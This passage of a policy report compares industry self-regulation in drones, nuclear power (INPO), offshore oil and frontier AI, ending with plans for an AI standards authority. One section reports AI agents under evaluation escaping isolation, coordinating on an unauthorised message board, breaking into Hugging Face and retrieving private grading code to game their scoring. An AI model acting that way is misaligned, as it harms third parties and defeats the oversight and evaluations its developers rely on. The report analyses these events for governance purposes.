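The lack of an internet connection has also become a problem for the companies that wanted one. Commercial operators told GAO that a local broadcast cannot support long-range traffic management, but a commercial drone group reported little willingness in the industry to build a second system voluntarily. The FAA says the final rule will provide a way forward. Commercial UAV News' *The Report That Might Explain the Delay in Part 108* suggests that poor compliance with remote identification and the end of DJI's blocks may have helped delay the long-range rule. If so, careful companies faced delays because of the behaviour of hobbyists and a manufacturer they did not control.

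The groups have disagreed less about stopping dangerous drones. For years only a few federal departments could legally jam or seize a drone, even though local police were usually the first to respond near an airport. GAO recommended that Congress consider changing the law. AUVSI backed the SAFER SKIES Act, and the Commercial Drone Alliance has generally supported wider powers, provided that police do not bring down lawful flights.

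That condition depends on officers being able to recognise a lawful flight. Remote identification should help them, but if only a third of recreational drones broadcast it, a drone that doesn't is much more likely to belong to a careless hobbyist than to an attacker.

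## Nuclear operators' peer inspection and attempts to copy it

Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry has therefore largely avoided the problem of the drone groups, which could not control owners who never joined them. INPO inspects its members' plants, grades them and tells the other members' chief executives the results. People who want an industry to police itself usually cite INPO as the example of success.

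INPO does not lobby; the Nuclear Energy Institute, a separate body in Washington, does that for the industry. In a chapter it wrote for *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), published by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), INPO explains that campaigning for nuclear power could damage its credibility and its nonprofit tax status. The division also lets INPO criticise a plant without having to lobby for the industry at the same time. The separation is not complete, because the two institutes cooperate on training and technical guidance and many of the same companies fund both.

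### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open in a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

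A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", as well as follow stricter government rules. Operators founded INPO two months later, in December 1979. Until then, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", according to the political scientist Joseph Rees. His 1994 study *Hostages of Each Other* is the standard account of INPO. INPO's first president was Dennis Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the first nuclear submarine.

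### How the inspections work

The Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill, considered INPO as a model for oil companies. Its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes INPO inspection teams of about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, which a government regulator usually can't do.

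An inspection took five to six weeks. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and the rest writing and reviewing its report. Inspectors watched control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and looked at how departments worked together. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they encouraged people to tick boxes.

INPO then graded each site from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all the utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade.

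| Grade | Share of sites around 2010 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | Public congratulations at the conference dinner |
| 2 | 40–50% | No special treatment |
| 3 or 4 | 10–15% | For a 4, the chief executive had to explain the problem to the others on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | Supposed to trigger a shutdown |

One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Chemical executives put similar pressure on each other under Responsible Care, but in the program's early years they could judge firms only by the firms' own reports.

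INPO has since made its inspections lighter for good performers. Large peer reviews, with 18 to 25 experts, now alternate with smaller visits, which may involve only a handful of people at a well-run plant. Between visits, INPO's staff monitor data that the plants send every month. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive, reports that a little under 70 per cent of stations were in the category that receives the least attention by January 2026. INPO wants to raise that to 90 per cent by 2030. Lighter inspections let INPO spend more effort on weaker plants, but they also make it more dependent on its data to detect when a good plant starts to decline.

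### What backs up the grades

Apart from embarrassment, utilities have several reasons to take a bad grade seriously, including insurance. Nuclear plants insure their own property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns collectively and which charges lower premiums to sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight. None had ever left, but the Oil Spill Commission thought that one that did would in practice soon risk losing its cover.

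Tying insurance to INPO membership largely solves the free-rider problem. An ordinary trade association that expels a member loses the member's dues and any influence over it, while the firm goes on much as before. If INPO suspends a member for refusing to cooperate, the company could lose its insurance. INPO usually presses the member's chief executive first, then goes to its board of directors.

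INPO also runs the accreditation of the training programmes that operators and maintenance staff must complete. An accrediting board reviews each programme every six years and can put it on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Three of the five people on each panel must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC accepts this accreditation as a way of meeting its own training rule, so a utility that loses it also has a compliance problem with the government.

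The NRC is the most important backstop. Its inspectors check whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO's inspectors look for the industry's best practice. If INPO discovers a violation, it first tells the utility, which is supposed to report it. If the utility does not, INPO has to make sure the NRC finds out.

Nuclear operators also have a financial reason to support INPO. Its budget is about $110 million a year, and Place, the INPO executive, puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at around $10 million. On those figures, INPO would pay for itself by preventing 11 such shutdowns a year nationwide. Safety and profit don't coincide this closely in every industry. Chemical firms, for example, could often save money by preventing accidents but not by cutting emissions.

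Electric utilities behaved differently when these conditions were absent. According to the Oil Spill Commission, utilities opposed regulation of the toxic ash from their coal plants and offered a voluntary plan, and the government backed off. In 2008 a dam failed in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The chairman of American Electric Power told reporters in 2010 that he always knew what was happening at his two Michigan reactors, but "less so" at two of his coal units (Claims Journal). So an unusual sense of responsibility among utility executives probably explains little of INPO's success.

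### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran and partly owned, is the usual evidence of INPO's power. The Oil Spill Commission, which drew on Rees's study, writes that INPO's concerns about the plant prompted the NRC to shut it down, and that INPO then criticised the company so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

INPO's own chronology is less flattering about the first part. It appears in a letter to the company's board from INPO's president, Zack Pate, which Austin (1988), the president of Philadelphia Electric, forwarded to the NRC. The main events were:

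- **December 1984.** INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining and told the company's top executives.
- **December 1985.** INPO gave the plant a 5, its worst grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low".
- **October 1986.** After some improvement, INPO raised the grade to 4.
- **March 1987.** The NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift.
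- **September 1987.** INPO inspected the plant again and returned it to a 5.
- **January 1988.** Pate sent the letter to the board.

The plant therefore ran for about 15 months after INPO gave it the worst possible grade. INPO also did not discover the sleeping operators. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, and when nothing changed, they told the NRC. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), an NRC paper, likewise says that the agency acted on information it received that month. People interviewed after the shutdown reported video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

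The NRC had been slow too. It had criticised the plant's management in June 1986, and its chairman had met privately with the chief executive that November. Both watchdogs knew that the plant was badly run, but neither stopped it until outsiders gave them specific information.

INPO was much more effective after the shutdown. The company blamed the operators and submitted a recovery plan that focused on the plant, but INPO and a panel from other utilities insisted that the trouble started at headquarters. When the company refused to let INPO see the interviews from its internal investigation, Pate argued with a senior executive until he gave in. In his letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that nobody at headquarters had been held accountable for it. INPO asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's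 co-owners and the NRC.

Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January. He resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. The NRC could keep the reactors closed, but would have found it harder to tell a company's board that its executives were the problem. INPO could do that with some authority because its criticism came from people who ran reactors themselves. However, INPO had been making similar criticisms for three years, with little effect until the government's order was costing the company money.

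### What the performance figures can show

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time. By 2010 they had been running more than 90 per cent of the time for three years, and the median reactor now runs more than 93 per cent of the time. Emergency shutdowns have become much rarer, and workers' collective exposure to radiation is near its lowest level ever.

Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two record years. INPO aims to halve the number of "consequential events", possible precursors of something worse, between 2021 and 2030. In its January 2025 chapter for the NRC, INPO called this target "challenging". A year later, Place said the industry had beaten its annual goal every time. Both statements could be true if the later goals are steeper, but outsiders can't check because INPO keeps most of its data private.

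INPO almost certainly contributed to the long-term improvement, but nobody can say how much. Economists could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical firms. Every nuclear operator joined INPO, so there is nobody to compare them with. At least three other things changed over the same period:

- The NRC tightened its rules and inspections after Three Mile Island.
- The fleet got older. Many reactors were new in 1980 and still had teething troubles, which their operators learned to fix. Some of the worst reactors later closed, which raised the average for the rest.
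- From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Owners could then earn more by keeping a reactor running, and companies with many reactors bought plants from companies with one or two.

Market reform can explain only the later part of the rise, which was already well under way when the reform began. The NRC's changes are the hardest to separate from INPO's because both began with the same accident. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns. This is some evidence in INPO's favour, though it depends on modelling assumptions that a comparison with non-members would not need. Place himself gives the utilities most of the credit.

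These figures also measure reliability better than they measure the risk of a catastrophe. The United States has had no meltdown at a commercial plant since 1979, a period of about 4,500 reactor-years (about 100 reactors over 45 years). If each reactor had a yearly risk of one in 500, about nine meltdowns would have been likely, so the true risk must have been lower than that. But with a risk of one in 4,500, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. The clean record could therefore mean that the fleet is extremely safe or that it has been fairly lucky.

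### Secrecy and Davis-Besse

INPO does not publish its grades or inspection reports, and it expects members to keep its documents out of litigation. It argues that plant workers would stop speaking frankly if their words could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This is a serious argument, since much of what inspectors learn comes from conversation. But the secrecy also keeps people who live near a plant from learning how inspectors rate it. In 1986, Peach Bottom's neighbours had no way to know that the industry's own inspectors considered it one of the worst plants in the country. INPO also had most success there after it took its criticism beyond the plant's executives to the board and the regulator.

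The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. It has also accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough. INPO's board consists mainly of utility executives. A council of 10 to 15 outsiders has only an advisory role.

The most worrying failure was at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the valve problem before Three Mile Island. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the high-pressure water. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, as at Three Mile Island.

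Acid deposits on the lid and rust that repeatedly clogged filters inside the building had been warning signs for years, while INPO and the NRC were both inspecting the plant. The NRC had considered ordering it to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002. Peer inspectors know what to look for because they run similar plants, but for the same reason they may share the industry's mistakes. Many engineers, for example, had assumed that acid on a hot lid would dry out and do little damage.

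In 2003 INPO began special inspection visits to look for leaks and corrosion of this kind, and the next year it published principles for a strong safety culture. This was a good response because it changed what inspectors looked for at every similar plant, but it came after a near miss that the system was meant to prevent.

### An INPO for oil

On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. The explosion killed 11 workers and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama appointed, urged the industry to create a safety institute modelled on INPO.

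The commission insisted that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, should not run the proposed safety body. API wrote technical standards that the government often adopted as regulations, and it also lobbied against regulation. People in the industry told the commission that API's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every operator could already meet. API had also resisted a federal rule requiring offshore companies to have complete safety management systems, although many of the same companies already used them in the North Sea. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked.

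API objected that the commission had done "a great disservice" to the industry's workers by casting doubt on the whole industry because of one accident (Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). In March 2011 API set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside its own organisation. It defended the arrangement by saying that the programme would belong to its standards arm, and that this arm had separate funding and regular outside audits (quoted in McIntyre, 2011, *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry*).

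The offshore industry had some reasons not to copy INPO exactly, but none of them required the new body to be part of a lobbying association. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while drilling rigs move between wells with very different geology. The offshore industry was also more fragmented, though the nuclear industry had been fragmented too before Three Mile Island. Offshore companies also worried about revealing technical secrets to rivals and breaking antitrust law.

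The government did make one large change in autumn 2010, when it required offshore operators to have the safety management systems that API had resisted. This gave the new centre much of its work. API's *Advancing Safety and Sustainability Offshore Through COS* explains that the centre helps companies build those systems and accredits the outside firms that audit them. The centre's method is therefore closer to the later version of Responsible Care than to INPO's peer inspections and grades.

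In 2016 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, repeated the call for an independent safety body with no advocacy role. Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016) says the committee thought the centre could become that body. Companies working in the Gulf would have had to join. The centre's director replied, "We'd love for everybody to be a member", but added that non-members could already use its tools (Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*).

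Winter (2022) reports in *Safety first, safety always* that API was still running it six years later. API also kept its role in writing standards. Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz studied how API adapted after the spill and found that the new federal regulator endorsed the arrangement.

The centre seems to have done some good. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog about offshore safety, credits it with strengthening companies' safety systems and spreading lessons between them, but faults it for not collecting enough performance data. Without that data, it is hard to tell whether the centre has made drilling safer, or how much of any improvement came from the new federal rule. No one can prove that an independent body would have done better, either. But oil companies can stay out of the centre without the kind of penalty a utility would face for leaving INPO, which is probably as great a weakness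 as the centre's connection to API.

### The reluctance of new reactor companies

INPO now also has a membership problem. Dozens of companies want to build new kinds of reactor, often much smaller than existing ones, and many have never run a nuclear plant. In April 2026, Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. The supplier programme had 11 reactor vendors in total, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies.

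Among the newcomers, Aalo Atomics said it was "too early" to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors, while Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme that year. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, thought that young companies would question any cost that didn't directly help them make money. Young companies also have designs to protect from competitors.

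Some of this is reasonable. INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants, and a company that has a design but no reactor has little to inspect. A very small reactor also contains much less radioactive material, so its worst accident should be less severe. But the public might not distinguish between small and large reactors, so an accident at a small one could damage every utility in the country. INPO's existing members therefore have a strong reason to bring the newcomers in, while the newcomers have a chance to free ride on the members' reputation.

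On 21 July 2026 TerraPower announced that INPO had accepted it as a member. According to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026), no company of its kind had joined before. TerraPower was already in the supplier programme, so it was one of the easier companies to persuade.

The government plans to rely more on the industry. The NRC intends to reduce its inspections of power plants, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh, who worked at INPO on loan from a utility before joining the commission, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That is a fair argument for the existing plants, but not for companies that INPO doesn't inspect. Even for the existing plants, Peach Bottom suggests that INPO's criticism works best when a company also fears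 the regulator.

Some newcomers will have little choice but to deal with INPO. Companies that license a plant under the NRC's traditional rules must meet the agency's training requirement, and insurers will probably ask about INPO's standards. But the Department of Energy, not the NRC, authorises the reactors in the pilot programme, and Place said in January that INPO had not yet decided what its role there would be. Five new reactor designs achieved a sustained chain reaction between June and early November, according to POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

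## AI developers' safety forums

Leading AI developers run one joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, and three of them plan another. The Forum's members warn each other about dangerous flaws in their models, but the Forum doesn't inspect or grade its members as INPO does nuclear plants. The planned body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models and decide who is qualified to audit developers. The three companies intend to launch it without government oversight, although the brokerage regulator it is based on, FINRA, gets most of its power from the law and a supervising agency.

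### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The six members fund the nonprofit, and their representatives sit on its board. Membership is open to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to the Forum's work.

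The Forum's three mandates are to develop good industry practice, advance the science of AI safety, and create secure ways to share information about risks. It publishes briefs and technical reports on topics such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. It also helped set up the AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research and began in 2023 with more than $10 million from philanthropists and the Forum's founding companies.

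The Forum's publications are advisory, and it doesn't audit its members against a code or penalise them. Its formal requirements are therefore weaker than those Responsible Care set for chemical firms in the 1990s, when each chief executive at least had to sign an annual self-assessment.

Some important companies are also outside the Forum, including the chip maker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Both were among the six companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September 2026, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

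### What members agreed to share

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about serious risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that experts and lawyers from the companies had spent the previous year settling its scope and legal protections. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

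| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), or corrupted training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods and signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, or acting without human control |

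If a researcher at one company discovers a jailbreak that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the same prompt may well work on a rival's model. Under the agreement, the company can tell the other five companies before the prompt spreads online. The Forum had already tried something similar on a small scale when it helped notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's threat reports.

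Members may use what they learn only for safety and security. For example, they can train a model to resist a new attack or add the attack to their tests. This restriction makes it less risky to be candid with competitors, who could otherwise use details of what a model can do for commercial gain.

AI developers can agree to share information about flaws about as easily as chemical firms agreed on CHEMTREC, because sharing costs little and doesn't require anyone to delay a product. But sharing is voluntary, so developers may still be tempted to stay quiet about an embarrassing flaw.

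The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the Forum's original mandate as connecting industry, civil society and government, but its member companies have so far run the information-sharing exchange only among themselves. They plan to try it with other frontier developers next and to explore sharing with governments.

### What outsiders can check

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. Three months later, the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across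 member firms".

This is probably true, because a company that learns of a flaw in its own model has a strong reason to fix it. But the Forum didn't say how many warnings had been shared, describe a specific case, or disclose which members had contributed and how quickly flaws were fixed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether many members share information actively or a single company does most of the sharing.

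Some secrecy is necessary, since a description of a working jailbreak is also a set of instructions. However, the Forum could publish totals without revealing details, for example that members had shared 40 flaws in a year and fixed 35 within a month. CHEMTREC publishes similar yearly totals.

The problem goes well beyond the Forum. In a paper on auditing AI companies, Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

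### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May, separates three activities that people often confuse:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, before anything goes wrong | Within a set time after an incident | As soon as someone discovers an incident |
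| Who is involved | Companies, researchers and governments | A company notifies an authority | Mainly the developer, with outside help |
| Purpose | To learn and prevent harm | To keep the authorities informed | To contain the damage and recover |
| Usually compulsory? | No | Yes | Depends on the case |

The distinction is useful because each activity can fail separately. A government may receive a prompt report but have nobody able to act on it, and companies may exchange warnings every week without having a plan for a successful attack. The nuclear industry, for example, failed at sharing information before Three Mile Island.

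The Forum also recommends how governments should write reporting rules. It wants them to define reportable incidents precisely, with input from the companies that must report, and to set deadlines that allow for thorough analysis. Companies would generally report near misses through voluntary channels. The Forum warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing a problem triggers a duty to report it.

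The last point is a reasonable worry, and INPO makes a similar argument for keeping its inspection reports private. But the advice also suits the members, since narrow definitions and longer deadlines would mean fewer and later reports about them. The conflict over deadlines could be resolved fairly simply if companies sent a short notice within days and a full analysis later. The conflict over near misses is harder to resolve, because a regulator that never hears about them can't notice if they become more common.

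The brief gives the lead role in incident response to "the affected developer's technical, legal, and security teams". Outside lawyers, technical consultants, security contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies may also help. The brief sets out no emergency role for the Forum itself. Two months later, this arrangement was tested in an incident where the attackers were the developer's own agents.

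### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

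The facts came out over several months and from different places:

- **July.** The agents broke into Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July. They changed settings in the evaluation and retrieved private grading code.
- **August.** METR published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*
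- **September.** The New York Times reported that staff had raised security concerns months before the break-in and that OpenAI had ignored them. The company's emails showed executives calling for faster testing, as Duball recounts. By the end of the month OpenAI also faced a class action, which alleged that the break-in violated a computer-fraud law.
- **November.** California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

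OpenAI published an account of the incident and called it a "warning shot". There is no public record of the Forum taking part in the response.

The Forum's agreement was poorly suited to this kind of emergency. It covers both hacking and agents acting without human control, which were both involved in the break-in. But a warning sent through the exchange would have reached OpenAI's competitors and not the victim, Hugging Face, which is not a member. The Forum's published plans also included no equivalent of CHEMTREC's hotline that a company could call if someone else's AI agents were attacking it.

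METR's investigation was the most encouraging part of the response because it gave the public findings from outside the company at fault. But such investigations are not a dependable safeguard. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis by three former officials and policy experts, points out that outside evaluators work at a developer's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. METR's report also did not establish what OpenAI's managers had known beforehand. Journalists learned about the staff warnings from company emails, and the lawsuits may reveal more.

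### The plan for a standards authority

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. Under the proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had proved effective, they would have to go through it to release a model in the United States.

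Hassabis modelled his proposal on FINRA, and within days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar idea, which the Treasury secretary had been involved in developing. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). AFP reported in Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that OpenAI traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal.

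Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027 and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The companies initially wanted the government involved. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, gives the fullest public account of what changed. The White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

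The authority would have four main tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turn the promises that developers have already made into specific practices
- decide what qualifies a person or firm to audit a developer

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some in the group doubted it had the resources to keep up. The group also had not decided who could join.

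Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out how the proposed authority would enforce its standards. This is the plan's most important gap, because enforcement is the main thing that distinguishes FINRA from an ordinary trade association.

### Where FINRA gets its authority

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private nonprofit with more than 3,000 member firms. But federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises its work. In outline, the system works like this:

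1. FINRA drafts a rule and sends it to the SEC, which asks for public comment and can reject it.
2. FINRA's examiners inspect firms and can demand documents and testimony.
3. If a firm breaks a rule, a FINRA panel can fine, suspend or expel it.
4. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.

A broker can't escape a fine by resigning from FINRA, because it would then lose the right to deal with the public. The law therefore solves the free-rider problem that defeats most voluntary codes. The SEC can change FINRA's rules or withdraw its registration if FINRA serves the industry in ways that harm the public.

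Supervision also gives bodies like FINRA legal protection. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed New York Stock Exchange members to fix their commission rates, which would normally violate antitrust law, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of such rates. Courts sometimes require supervision, too. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because giving a private body that much unchecked power was probably unconstitutional.

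The table compares FINRA with the authority as press reports described it in September 2026.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Nearly all firms that trade securities with the public | Undecided, but no law compels anyone |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC | No government agency |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | Not announced |
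| Appeals | To the SEC and the courts | Not announced |
| Antitrust protection | Substantial, where the SEC supervises | No special protection |

Without a law behind the authority, developers could ignore its rules or leave, even if the rules were as good as FINRA's. A developer could also release a model that the authority had refused to certify. If the members agreed to withhold any model that failed certification, they would run the same antitrust risk as other competitors who jointly refuse to sell a product.

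The authority could still be useful despite these weaknesses. No law requires utilities to join INPO either, but their insurer and regulator give them strong reasons to cooperate. Insurers or large customers might eventually refuse to deal with an AI developer that lacks the authority's approval, though no such arrangement appears in the published accounts of the plan.

### The case for starting without the government

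The simplest argument for the authority is that there may otherwise be no standard at all. The White House had shelved its own plan, and Congress had not passed a federal law for frontier models. Companies can agree on a standard in months, and the government can adopt it later. Hassabis's proposal also had a voluntary first stage, so the companies could present the authority as an early version of what he proposed.

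Private companies also employ many of the people who can test frontier models. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations would prefer more independence from industry, but they agree that few people can do this testing in a scientifically valid way and that those people increasingly work in the private sector.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) notes that the president has controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026. A federal AI regulator could therefore approve or block a company's models for political reasons. Gadinis would rather have independent standards and auditors who check that each developer follows them.

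Gadinis thinks developers have already built most of what a standard would need. They publish safety frameworks listing the capabilities that would stop a launch, and they let some outsiders test models before release. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019. But companies can't by themselves prove to outsiders that they followed their own procedures.

Gadinis offers international accounting as a precedent. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write standards, and for about 25 years the committee operated as a club. Then the SEC refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began being paid by a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use their standards.

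The accountants' committee is good evidence that a private body can set respected standards without becoming an arm of the government, but weaker evidence that it can do so without government involvement. The committee became independent because a regulator demanded it, and the standards bind companies because governments require them. In 2009, securities regulators also gained a veto over who oversees the work. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would begin as a club, as the committee did in 1973, but nobody has yet told it that it must become independent to be recognized.

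### The risks of industry control

Critics doubt that AI companies will regulate themselves strictly. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only strong liability, regulation and a change in how companies compete would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions.

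Industry funding is one reason for doubt. The Council on Foreign Relations' experts compare developers that fund their own evaluators with banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this conflict by having more public members than industry members on its board, though the public members' priorities can still drift towards the industry's. For AI, the experts would go further and have companies fund shared testing tools but not the writing of standards. This would probably make the standards more credible, but someone else would have to pay for them.

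The possible choice of leaders raises a similar problem. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the head of METR. Barnes is an expert on the subject, but METR evaluates models, and the authority would decide who is qualified to audit developers, which might include METR. The working group had not yet contacted some of the people on its list, so it may well avoid this conflict.

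A standard would also be hard to write well. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations warn that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon reach top scores on the tests, and a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the model. DNA suppliers had the same problem with outdated checks when their consortium tested a company's screening only when it joined. A body with early access to every leading model would also be an attractive target for spies.

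One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum gave a different reason for being sceptical, which was that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another organisation. The Forum already had a mandate to develop good practice, so its members need to explain why a second body would succeed where the first has produced only advice. Supporters could reply that the authority would take on tasks the Forum lacks, above all qualifying auditors, but that reply will be convincing only if the auditors' findings have consequences.

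### Smaller and open-weight developers

Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers, who publish a model's internal parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Three large companies with mostly closed models would write the standards and could choose ones that suit their own products.

Cost is one reason safety rules can burden some developers more than others. If outside testing cost $1 million per model, testing one model would take 0.01 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10 per cent for one that earns $10 million. The content of the rules may matter even more. A company that runs its model on its own computers can practically follow a rule to watch for misuse and cut off offenders, but an open-weight developer can't comply because other people run the model.

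The authority could avoid much of the harm to small firms by covering only models above a capability threshold, and the working group seems to be moving toward this approach. The group expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of evaluations, but could include them later if their models reached the threshold. Those developers could then fairly object to having to follow standards they may have had no part in writing.

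However, a permanent exemption would be hard to justify. A dangerous model is no safer because a small company made it. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release is more valuable for these models than for closed ones. The critics' strongest demand is for a say in the standards, rather than an exemption from them.

### The plan in December 2026

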